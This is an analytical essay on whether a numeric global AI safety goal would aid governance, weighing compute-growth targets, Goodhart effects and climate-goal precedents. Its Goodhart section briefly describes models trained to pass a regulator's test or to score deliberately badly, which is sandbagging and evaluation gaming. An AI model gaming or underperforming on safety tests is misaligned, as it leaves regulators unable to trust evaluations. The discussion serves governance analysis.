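# Whether a numeric global AI safety goal would help or distort governance

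## What a numeric global AI safety goal would be, and the arguments for and against it

A numeric global AI safety goal would be a single number, agreed among states or AI developers worldwide, that defines a collective outcome to reach or avoid. The model is the climate goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments undertook to hold the rise in the world's average temperature well below 2°C above its pre-industrial level and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments and companies have signed many texts about the dangers of advanced AI, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than they are. But as of December 2026, none of the main texts contains a figure that the world as a whole should stay under.

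People who work on AI governance (the laws, agreements and company rules that steer how developers build and use AI) disagree about whether there should be a numeric global safety goal. Supporters think a number would give scattered efforts a common direction. Critics expect that nobody could justify the number and that developers would learn to meet it without becoming any safer.

### What a number does in a treaty of pledges

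Under the Paris Agreement's system of pledge and review, each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions, and every few years the parties review their collective progress. Nearly every state could sign because none had to accept a figure set by others for its own emissions. The weakness is that every pledge can look respectable when judged alone.

The temperature goal makes it possible to check whether countries' separate pledges add up to enough. Suppose scientists estimate that the world must cut emissions by 30 units to stay under the goal, and three countries pledge cuts of 10, 6 and 4. Even if all three keep their pledges, the cuts will fall 10 units short. Without the goal, nobody could calculate that gap. The goal does not limit what any one country owes. The climate scientist Rogelj (2024) points out that countries must also produce plans that reflect their "highest possible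 ambition", and that this duty would remain if warming passed 1.5°C.

A numeric goal is harder to apply to AI because AI risks may not add up the way emissions do. Warming depends on total emissions, so a tonne saved in Brazil makes up for a tonne emitted in Poland. Some AI risk is similar: if ten developers each ran an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1% per year, and any developer that pledged to halve its share and did so would lower the total. But if the danger comes from the single most capable model, the relevant figure is a maximum, and restraint by nine developers does not offset the risk from the tenth. A pledge then helps only if the leading developer makes it, or if everyone does. The two proposals closest to an AI counterpart of 1.5°C, one from 2023 and one from November 2026, both concern a maximum.

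### Goal, limit and trigger

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three uses of a number. A goal describes a collective outcome without specifying who must do what to achieve it. A limit is a number that an actor may not exceed. A trigger is a number that an actor may exceed, but doing so creates duties such as testing or reporting.

The clearest example of a numeric AI goal is in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, where Nardo (2023) proposed that humanity hold the growth of training runs, the computations that produce AI models, below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is equivalent to 58% growth a year. The largest runs were then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or a little more than threefold, each year. Nardo explicitly presented the target as a counterpart to the 2°C climate target and attached no policy to it.

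The same essay also proposes limits. Nardo took 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training compute) as the size of a leading training run in 2022 and extended the line from there to set a ceiling for each year. In 2026, no model anywhere could be trained with more than about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This turns the goal into a limit that a particular company can break. The EU's AI Act provides an example of a trigger. The developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the authorities, and normally must also evaluate the model and report incidents, but may keep selling it.

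The criticisms that apply depend on whether the number is a trigger or a limit. A trigger can't be faulted for stopping nobody. Not knowing where danger begins is a strong objection to a limit, because a misplaced limit either blocks harmless work or allows the harm, while a misplaced trigger leads to some unneeded tests or misses some needed ones.

People have suggested four quantities for a numeric goal. The probability of catastrophe is the chance, per year or per decade, that AI causes harm above some defined scale. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, which a developer can count and an inspector can roughly check. A capability score combines a model's results on many standard tests into a single index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss means a better model. Of the four,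 people care directly only about the probability, which nobody can measure. The other three are measurable proxies for it.

### The case for a number

The theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central station, and nearly everyone picked noon. People chose noon because each expected the other to choose it, even though eleven would have been just as good. Schelling called such an option a focal point. He argued that focal points also settle bargains between parties who can talk but want different things. When many settlements would do, negotiators tend to stop at a round number or an equal split, because a party that gives way there has less reason to fear that its rival will push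 for more.

States and AI developers are arguably in that position. Many of them might accept some restraint, but each would prefer the version that binds its rivals hardest, and there are countless versions to choose from. A well-known number could give them one to settle on. Nardo's essay follows this reasoning and gives no official justification for its figure of 0.2, on the ground that a target should unite people whose reasons differ. It also fixes the baseline for the ceiling at 1 January 2022, which Nardo called the "Schelling date". If the baseline were instead the largest model in existence on the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser ceiling would gain by stalling.

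Nobody could manipulate this baseline, but the leading developer had already exceeded it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the essay appeared. By the estimate that Nardo used, its training took 2.8 × 10^25 operations, about 18 times the ceiling for 2023, and the ceiling would not have risen to that level until March 2029. Every developer without such a model would have had to accept second place for six years. Parties will not settle on even a conspicuous point if some of them find it unacceptable.

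A numeric goal is also easy to communicate. Nardo credits the 2°C target with benefits including a clear and measurable goal, common knowledge of what the other parties want, and a shared picture of success. Ministers and voters with no training in machine learning can ask whether the world is above or below a number.

A numeric global goal would also give outsiders a way to judge whether AI companies' safety promises are enough together. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which the risks from their models would become intolerable, and each company then defined its thresholds in its own terms. Outsiders can try to check whether a company has kept its promise, but they can't tell whether all the promises together are enough, because no one has said how much is enough. The think tank CFG, in recommendations for the AI summit that followed in Paris,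 urged governments to agree on standardised international risk thresholds, starting with interim thresholds expressed in words and improving them over time.

The stronger argument for a numeric goal is that it can show how far a set of pledges falls short, which a goal stated in words cannot do. The argument that a number gives parties a focal point to converge on is weaker, because Schelling's theory of focal points does not favour numbers as such. In one of his examples, from the conduct of war, "no gas" can hold as a limit where "some gas" cannot, because "some" raises the questions of how much, where and by whom. Zero works there because using no gas differs in kind from using some. Growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year does not differ in kind from growth of 0.25. If the purpose is only to converge, a short sentence may work as well as a number.

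### False precision

A numeric safety goal can be more precise than the evidence behind it. Nobody has worked out how to convert a quantity of compute, a test score or a loss figure into a probability of catastrophe. The catastrophes people fear most have not happened, so there are no past cases to count, and estimates rest on judgement.

Nardo's target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year illustrates the problem. It would put the ceiling in 2050 at about 4 × 10^29 operations, while a rate of 0.1 would make the ceiling some 630 times lower and a rate of 0.3 some 630 times higher. Nardo mentions that AI training compute grew at about 0.2 before 2012, when the success of an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the modern boom, and that an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT. These are sensible reasons to go slower, but they don't show that the rate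 should be 0.2 rather than 0.1.

A poorly founded number does the most damage later, once officials repeat it without its caveats and companies plan their investments around it. Researchers who then find that danger begins at a lower level will be told that the number is settled, while those who find that it begins higher will look like lobbyists. The number may also discredit the concern behind it, because hostile journalists who ask how it was derived will find that it has no derivation.

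Supporters can answer that noon had no derivation either. This seems fair for a goal that the parties expect to revise, but it is a poor defence of a limit. A company that has to abandon a costly training run because it narrowly exceeds the limit will ask how the number was chosen, and it deserves an answer.

### Goodhart effects

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. In AI, the worry is usually that a proxy stops being a good guide once people are rewarded or punished based on it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

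In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the true quantity plus some error, so selecting for an extreme value of the proxy also selects for error. In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the true quantity over the ordinary range but diverges from it at the extremes, where nobody had data when they chose the proxy. A loss figure might track danger well among one decade's models and badly among the next decade's. In the causal variant, the proxy and danger are correlated, but neither causes the other. Suppose dangerous models have come from companies with large computers mainly because those companies also employ the best researchers. A cap on computers would then leave most of the danger in place. In the adversarial variant, other people manipulate the proxy to serve their own aims. A developer may train a model to do well on the regulator's test, or to do badly if the regulator wants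 to see a bad result.

An example with invented figures shows how much a test score can overstate a model's safety. A regulator tests models for danger and approves any that score 30 or less. Across the models that a developer could produce, true danger averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The test adds a random error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10, and both follow a bell curve. Danger and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of a score's distance from 50 is error. The developer trains many versions and submits one that scores 30. Its expected true danger is 50 − ½ × 20 = 40, so half of the apparent 20-point improvement is expected to be test error, even though the developer didn't cheat.

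Now suppose the developer trains a model on questions like those in the test, which lowers its score by 20 points without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A model of average danger, which would have scored about 50, now scores about 30 and passes. The regulator sees the same 30 as before, but this time none of the improvement reflects a safer model.

The objection is severe for AI because the developer knows far more about the model than the regulator does and can try again as often as its budget allows. Developers themselves produce every proxy that people have suggested for a global number. How hard they would try to manipulate it depends on the consequences of the result. A limit that decides whether a company may release its main product gives it a strong reason to cheat, whereas a goal with no penalty for missing it gives companies little reason to cheat or to change their behaviour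 in any other way.

### Limits that become permissions

A numeric ceiling on AI risk could lead developers to let risk rise to that level, because people tend to treat anything below a limit as approved. Where the speed limit is 70, for example, much of the traffic goes at 70.

Without a limit, a developer that wants to train a much larger model has to explain why it thinks the step is safe, if only to its own staff. Once a limit exists, the developer can point to it, and critics have to explain why a permitted model is dangerous. Competition then pushes companies toward the limit. A company that would have stopped at half the permitted level sees a rival go up to the limit, and its investors ask why it doesn't do the same. Nardo's ceiling would rise a hundredfold every decade regardless of what anyone had learned about safety. On this view, a limit could leave the world with more dangerous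 models than it would have had without one.

Some of this can be tested, and laboratory games in which groups must work together to avoid crossing a threshold provide relevant evidence. The Paris Agreement also offers a partial remedy. It commits countries to their highest possible ambition as well as to the temperature goal, so no government can properly claim that warming of 1.4°C entitles it to relax. An AI agreement could likewise combine its ceiling with a duty to show adequate safeguards at every level below it. It is unclear whether anyone would enforce this vaguer duty when they could point to the exact ceiling instead.

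### Metrics that go out of date

A measure can also stop tracking the danger without anybody gaming it, because the technology changes. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. Temperature doesn't have this problem, since a degree will mean the same in 2050 as it did in 1990.

If such improvements halve the operations needed for a given performance each year, effective compute could grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year (1.58 × 2) under a ceiling that rises by 58% a year, even with every developer complying. That is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the same rate as the growth in raw compute that Nardo set out to slow.

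Nardo foresaw this and proposed adjusting the compute count for innovations that save operations. If an innovation cuts the operations needed for a given test performance by a factor of ten, a run of 10^24 operations that uses it counts as 10^25. The correction is sound in principle, but it removes the main attraction of compute, which is that anyone with access to the machines can count operations. To find the factor, someone has to decide which tests define performance and then get developers to disclose methods that they guard closely, and the company that made the discovery has an interest in reporting a small factor. Correcting the metric therefore keeps it from going out of date but brings back false precision and Goodhart effects. Nardo also kept the metric out of the target. The statement leaves open how to measure growth, so that later consultations could replace the measure and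 keep the goal. This makes the goal more durable, but two governments could sign it and still disagree about whether the world was meeting it.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The international texts on AI state their aims in words and set no collective numeric goal. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used to do.

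The most prominent voluntary text of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. The accord sets no ceiling on compute or capability and no tolerable level of risk. An auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but has no common standard for how safe the result should be. Trump called the pact "morally binding". *Trump's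 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord raises the possibility of later laws and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

The United States and China have so far only moved towards talks on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the plan for the next round, in Shenzhen in November, was to share testing methods and create a direct alert line for serious incidents. Shared testing methods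 would help the two governments compare measurements, which they must be able to do before they can agree on a number.

At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

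Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out four guardrails as the compact's basis: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of the guardrails includes a number. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, which could eventually provide something to measure.

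Among the leading developers, OpenAI has come nearest to asking for a number. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for governments to develop common measures of progress and shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but didn't say where any bar should sit. On 30 November the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is pretraining loss on another scale, but the threshold values are left for later. Because the limits are to evolve, Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called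 the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But a ceiling that rises only when developers prove their safeguards does constrain them. How much it constrains them depends on how demanding the proof is, and there is no agreed standard for that yet either.

Trump and Xi, the British government and OpenAI have all settled on some version of the principle that humans stay in control, so the focal point that has emerged is stated in words rather than as a number. This fits Schelling's theory, because the principle marks a difference in kind and nobody wants to be seen opposing it. It is also easy to accept because nobody can yet say how far any government or company falls short of it.

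### Five questions for the earlier cases

States and regulators have used numbers to manage other shared dangers: degrees of warming, quantities of ozone-destroying chemicals, warship tonnage, counts of missile launchers, and the yearly chance of a reactor accident. Some of these numbers were goals and others were limits, so a lesson from one kind does not automatically apply to the other. Five questions connect each case to the dispute about AI.

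1. Did the number help the parties converge? An agreement that contains a number is weak evidence. Better evidence is that parties with different first choices moved towards it.
2. Was the number more exact than the knowledge behind it, and if so, did that do any harm?
3. Did actors work on the measure instead of the danger?
4. Did they build up to the number, including those who would otherwise have stopped short of it?
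5. Could the parties revise the number, or the thing it measured, when technology moved?

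## The 2°C and 1.5°C climate goals

The temperature goals are the closest thing to a working model for a numeric AI safety goal. In the 1970s, the economist William Nordhaus drew a line at 2°C on a graph of past and projected temperatures. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces how an advisory group on greenhouse gases revived the figure in 1990, how the German government's climate advisers derived it again in 1995, and how the European Union adopted it in 1996. The world's governments accepted it at Cancún in 2010. Small island states and the poorest countries pushed for 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 included both numbers.

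### From a temperature to a national pledge

People can't tell what a temperature goal requires of them until someone converts it into emissions. The conversion is possible because carbon dioxide (CO2) stays in the air so long that the warming it causes is roughly proportional to the total ever emitted. As a rule of thumb, another 200 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in its 2026 Emissions Gap Report, whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). A temperature limit therefore implies a fixed total of CO2. The part that the world has not yet emitted is the remaining carbon budget.

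The latest estimate of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes of CO2, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published on 10 November. The project expects the world to emit 43.3 billion tonnes this year. At that rate, the budget will last about three and a half years.

If emissions fell in a straight line from today's level to zero, the carbon budget would last twice as long, because total emissions would be half of what constant emissions would produce over the same period. The world would then have to reach zero in about seven years, in late 2033. In practice, the end point is net zero, when people remove as much CO2 from the air as they emit. The table repeats the calculation for three limits, using this year's emissions and the Global Carbon Project's budget estimates for January 2026.

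| Limit on warming | Budget from January 2026 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years at the 2026 rate | Net zero after a straight-line fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 170 | 4 | 2033 |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 12 | 2050 |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 24 | 2074 |

Raising the limit by 0.2°C allows about sixteen more years. On these figures, the common pledge of net zero by 2050 is consistent with a limit of 1.7°C. UNEP's more elaborate modelling produces a similar result. In the most ambitious pathway that UNEP still considers possible, CO2 emissions reach net zero around 2050 and warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C.

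Governments have never agreed on a rule for dividing the global budget among countries, so UNEP can only add up whatever they pledge. China produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions and has about 17% of its people. It would get 48 billion of the 150 billion tonnes if countries shared them in proportion to present emissions, and about 26 billion if they shared them by population. A rule that counted past emissions would give a third figure.

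Countries' combined pledges fall far short of the cuts in UNEP's pathway. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2. The pathway requires a 45% cut by 2035, to about 32 billion tonnes. The pledges, if fully implemented, would cut emissions by 11–15%, leaving about 50 billion tonnes or more. UNEP puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes, slightly less than those rounded percentages imply, assuming countries also deliver the cuts they have made conditional on outside help. The 1992 climate convention gave no basis for calculating such a gap, because governments promised only to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate.

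### How much of the number was science

The German advisers derived the 2°C limit from the highest global average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages, 16.1°C. They added half a degree of tolerance, which set the maximum at 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was about 15.3°C, 1.3°C below that maximum. Adding the 0.7°C the world had already warmed since pre-industrial times gives 2°C.

The half-degree tolerance was a judgement. A quarter of a degree would have produced a limit of 1.75°C, and a full degree 2.5°C. Pielke adds in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* that the temperature range came from an obscure 1987 analysis, and that the creators of the method later described their numbers as provisional. Nordhaus had called his own procedure "deeply unsatisfactory". By 2008 the preferred path in his models led to about 3.5°C, and in 2010 he told Carlo Jaeger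 that he had forgotten ever proposing 2°C.

Politicians left these caveats out. In 2009 G8 leaders, and then the Copenhagen Accord, cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Scientists had never collectively endorsed such a limit, as Reto Knutti, Joeri Rogelj and two colleagues pointed out in a critique published days before governments adopted the Paris Agreement. In a press release on the critique from IIASA (2015), a research institute in Austria, Rogelj said that a global climate target "will always be a political goal, not a scientific one". Harm grows across the whole range of warming, and scientific evidence alone cannot determine how much of it a society should accept. The Jaegers, quoted in NRDC's *An Argument of Degree*, wrote that policy makers have treated the limit "as a scientific result, scientists as a political issue."

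Making 2°C an official limit did not silence later evidence. The number was arbitrary and falsely precise, but it remained open to correction, at least in the direction of caution. Stefan Rahmstorf's *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2014) recounts that the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, once put the start of the risk of losing the Greenland ice sheet at 1.9°C of warming, then at 1°C in its next assessment. The Cancún texts already provided for a review of the limit, and findings like these helped the island states get 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement, while no government that wanted a looser limit got one.

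### What governments and courts did with the numbers

Jaeger and Jaeger distinguish three ways to defend the 2°C limit. The first treats it as a threshold between safety and catastrophe, and the second as the point where the benefits of cutting emissions stop exceeding the costs. They find that neither explains why the limit should be 2°C in particular. The third, which they favour, treats 2°C as a focal point in Schelling's sense. Governments, firms and investors need a common expectation about where the economy is going, and a well-known number is enough to provide one, even if its original justification was weak.

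The diplomatic record partly supports them. The Major Economies Forum, whose 16 members included Brazil, Russia, India and China, endorsed 2°C in 2009 alongside the European Union, which had promoted it for over a decade. These countries had very different interests and disagreed about much else. But the island states never accepted 2°C, and the Paris Agreement included two numbers because governments could not agree on one. Accepting a collective goal also demanded little of each government, because it did not commit any of them to a particular cut.

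The shift from 2°C to 1.5°C had more visible effects. A 2018 IPCC report, requested by the Paris parties, found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require CO2 emissions to reach net zero around 2050, compared with around 2070 for 2°C. Britain's climate law at the time required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. The government asked its official advisers to reconsider that target in light of the new goal, and in 2019 Parliament raised it to 100%. That year the European Union adopted a goal of climate neutrality by 2050. Japan and South Korea followed in 2020, and China promised carbon neutrality before 2060. By the Glasgow climate summit of 2021, countries with some form of net-zero pledge produced about nine-tenths of the world's economic output.

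The British case also suggests that governments may treat a limit as permission. For eleven years, Britain's target allowed a fifth of its 1990 emissions to continue in 2050, which officials could defend as a fair contribution to the 2°C goal. After the goal tightened, the same institutions concluded that Britain could reach net zero. The earlier target was apparently based more on the 2°C goal than on what they thought possible.

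Courts gave the goals more force than diplomats had. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court, ruling in the Urgenda case, upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020, a figure that came from IPCC scenarios for 2°C. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a national carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes, which government advisers had derived from a limit of 1.75°C. The judges found that the climate law would let the country use up nearly all of this budget by 2030 and leave younger people to face drastic restrictions afterwards. Parliament then brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

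Judges have had less success applying the global number to a single company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45% by 2030, roughly the average global cut in pathways to 1.5°C. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but found no scientific agreement on how large a percentage cut a particular oil company should make.

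In July 2025, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that 1.5°C had become the parties' agreed primary goal under the Paris Agreement. The UN General Assembly had requested the advisory opinion at Vanuatu's urging. The treaty lists 1.5°C second, after "well below 2°C", so the court relied on later decisions at the Glasgow and Dubai summits, where governments had resolved to pursue 1.5°C. It also held that each government's pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the goal. The opinion does not bind states, and it leaves open how to calculate an adequate contribution. Still, governments had tightened the operative number within six years of Paris without amending the treaty, and without a formal procedure for doing so like the one in the ozone treaty.

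### "Ditch the 2°C warming goal"

The best-known attack on the 2°C goal appeared in *Nature* in October 2014, while governments were preparing for the Paris climate talks. David Victor, a political scientist, and Charles Kennel, a former head of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, called the goal "wrong-headed" and "effectively unachievable", as Insurance Journal (2014) reported. They acknowledged that it had offered "a simple focal point" (quoted in National Geographic). But they complained that it had allowed governments to "pretend that they are organising for action" when most had done little, according to the environmental news site edie.

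In *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'* (2014), a release from the University of California, San Diego, Kennel argued that a global temperature goal is not linked to what individual countries do, so diplomats who negotiate over a temperature cannot tell what they are committing their countries to do. He and Victor wanted governments to track a set of planetary "vital signs" instead, including the heat stored in the oceans and an index of the risk from extreme weather.

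Victor and Kennel had pointed out that surface temperature had barely risen in 16 years. Rahmstorf, a climate scientist, replied within days that annual temperatures stray from the long-term trend by only about 0.1°C, which hardly matters when the limit is 2°C, and that an index of rare weather events would fluctuate far more. He also cited the IPCC's estimate that staying below 2°C would typically reduce annual consumption growth by 0.06 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.94%. He allowed that pessimism about politics might be justified, but objected to presenting it as a physical or economic limit.

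His more lasting argument is about which step in the chain of causes the number should limit. Governments could have limited the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air instead of temperature. But scientists then estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the planet by anywhere from 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and each improvement in that estimate could have forced governments to renegotiate the limit. Temperature is closer to the harm, and if the science changes, the goal can stay the same while researchers recalculate the emissions it allows.

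For the start of 2026, the Global Carbon Project estimated the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C at 170 billion tonnes, while the IGCC, another annual assessment by climate scientists, estimated 130 billion. The difference is about a year of emissions. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the lower estimate was unchanged from the year before, although the world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected. By UNEP's rule of thumb, an adjustment of 0.02°C shifts the budget by 40 billion tonnes. The chosen odds change the budget even more. A budget of 130 billion tonnes gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, while an 83% chance leaves only 30 billion.

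Governments did not reopen the goal after any of these revisions. If they had written a carbon budget into the treaty, they would have argued over it every year. This approach is hard to apply to AI because the quantity closest to the harm is the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Training compute and pretraining loss are easier to act on, but like the concentration limit that Rahmstorf advised against, a goal based on them would be open to dispute whenever researchers' understanding changed.

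Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of "Ditch the 2°C warming goal!"* rejects two claims it attributes to Victor and Kennel, that 2°C is out of reach and that nobody can translate it into emission limits for countries. Twelve years later, the first claim remains unsettled. Warming can still stay below 2°C, but only if emissions fall by about a quarter in the next decade, and they have not yet begun a sustained decline. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges. Victor and Kennel were half right on the second claim. Scientists can translate the goal into a global emissions total, but any division of that total among countries is a political choice, and the Shell judgment shows the same difficulty for a company.

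### Feasible on paper

In a 2015 comment in *Nature*, the German policy analyst Oliver Geden argued that climate advisers had kept 2°C looking achievable by changing their assumptions. Every year of high emissions used up more of the carbon budget, yet advisers kept saying that the world could still meet the goal if governments acted now. Modellers could keep the goal within reach in their models only by letting emissions exceed the budget and assuming that later generations would remove the excess from the air. A budget of 500 billion tonnes, for example, permits emissions of 800 billion if someone later removes 300 billion. Geden thought politicians had little reason to hurry while advisers kept giving them more time.

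The amounts of carbon removal assumed in climate pathways have not fallen. UNEP's 2026 pathway requires the world to remove and permanently store roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 this century, more than seven years of current emissions. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal methods, meaning everything except conventional ones such as planting forests, offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, or about two million tonnes a year. Spreading 320 billion tonnes over the second half of the century would mean removing 6.4 billion tonnes a year. To do all of this, the new methods would have to grow about 3,000-fold. UNEP says it is uncertain whether the world can remove this much.

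The emissions gap has the same weakness, because it depends on a benchmark that experts revise as emissions cuts are delayed. Measured against the 1.5°C pathway in the 2025 report, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020, the gap in 2035 would now be 25 billion tonnes. The 2026 report replaced that pathway with one in which cuts begin in 2025 and temperatures rise higher before falling, which reduced the gap to 16 billion tonnes. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, warned readers not to mistake this reduction for progress, because it came from a worse benchmark in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C instead of 1.6°C. UNEP disclosed the change and published both figures. Still, the best argument for a numeric goal is that it exposes a shortfall, and here the revision removed nine billion tonnes of shortfall because governments had failed for so long to cut emissions.

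National pledges can mislead in a similar way. Rogelj noted that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, while those on track have typically pledged less than current trends would deliver. A government can therefore get a good report by pledging little.

In a 2016 article, Geden proposed replacing the temperature goal with a goal of zero emissions. Nobody can say whether a given power station is compatible with 2°C, since that depends on what everyone else does. With a goal of zero, people can ask whether a particular country, industry or firm is on its way there, and its government or managers can't use the global total as an excuse. Zero also differs in kind from a small amount, as Schelling said of "no gas". The spread of net-zero pledges suggests that Geden was right about the appeal of zero. But most governments promised *net* zero, which allows the carbon removal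 that he distrusted, and they set dates by which few of the ministers who made the promises will still be in office. A temperature goal is also still needed to choose the date. Warming would differ by several tenths of a degree between reaching net zero in 2050 and in 2074, and only a limit on warming gives a reason to prefer the earlier date.

### After 1.5°C

In November 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called a temporary rise above 1.5°C inevitable, as recorded in the United Nations' *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy* (2025). Less than four months earlier, the International Court of Justice had named 1.5°C the world's primary goal. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP, in its October 2026 report, now considers it "imminent and unavoidable" that the world will exceed 1.5°C. UNEP defines the task as keeping the overshoot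 small and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Its best remaining pathway has about an even chance of achieving that return.

Officials disagree about whether the goal can still be met. The UN's information office for Western Europe headed its announcement, UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), with the statement that 1.5°C "is no longer viable". On the same day Anne Olhoff, one of the UNEP report's authors, said that the world could still attain the goals of the Paris Agreement (quoted in Shah, *Five Facts You Need To Know*, 2026). Both readings are possible because the treaty sets no date for its temperature goals and does not specify whether a temporary breach counts as failure. Jaeger and Jaeger had already argued in 2010 that if the goal is treated as a focal point, a temporary overshoot is no cause for panic.

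Some researchers feared that missing a numeric target would itself cause harm. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in 2019 against the slogan, drawn from the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, that the world had twelve years left to act. Action on climate change never becomes pointless. An artificial deadline can justify desperate measures before it expires, and if it passes without visible disaster, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm or that there is nothing left to save.

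That worry shaped the arguments of 2026. Berwyn (2026), in *Climate 'Overshoot' Is Coming*, quotes a warning from an earlier UNEP report, published in September, that "there are no good outcomes" if warming remains above 1.5°C. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research group Climate Analytics complained that the report said little about phasing out fossil fuels. Climate Action Tracker, which assesses governments' climate policies, wrote in its November *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that the coming breach must not become an excuse for defeatism. It also called for a stricter goal than before, with warming brought back to around 1.2–1.3°C by 2100.

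Campaigners have responded to the failure of the 1.5°C goal by raising their demands, while governments have neither raised their ambitions nor openly given up. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has been stalled for five years, with good and bad policies cancelling out, and that the latest round of pledges left its projection of warming by 2100 unchanged at 2.6°C. The stall began well before officials conceded that the world would pass 1.5°C, so the concession cannot have caused it. Rogelj attributes this year's worse outlook mainly to policy reversals in the United States, which owe more to an election than to despair about missing the goal. Fossil CO2 emissions should fall by 0.4% in 2026, but the Global Carbon Project attributes this partly to the oil shock from the Iran conflict. It is too early to tell whether passing 1.5°C strengthens or weakens climate action.

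The 1.5°C goal has survived being missed because warming of 1.6°C is still better than 1.7°C, and because removing CO2 could, in principle, reverse part of the damage. Whether an AI goal could also survive being missed depends on the danger. A steadily rising harm, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud, could exceed a ceiling and later be brought back below it, but if people lost control of a system, they might be unable to regain it. Experiments on how groups behave when a shared loss begins at a known or unknown point are closer to the loss-of-control case than the climate record is.

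### How much credit the goal deserves

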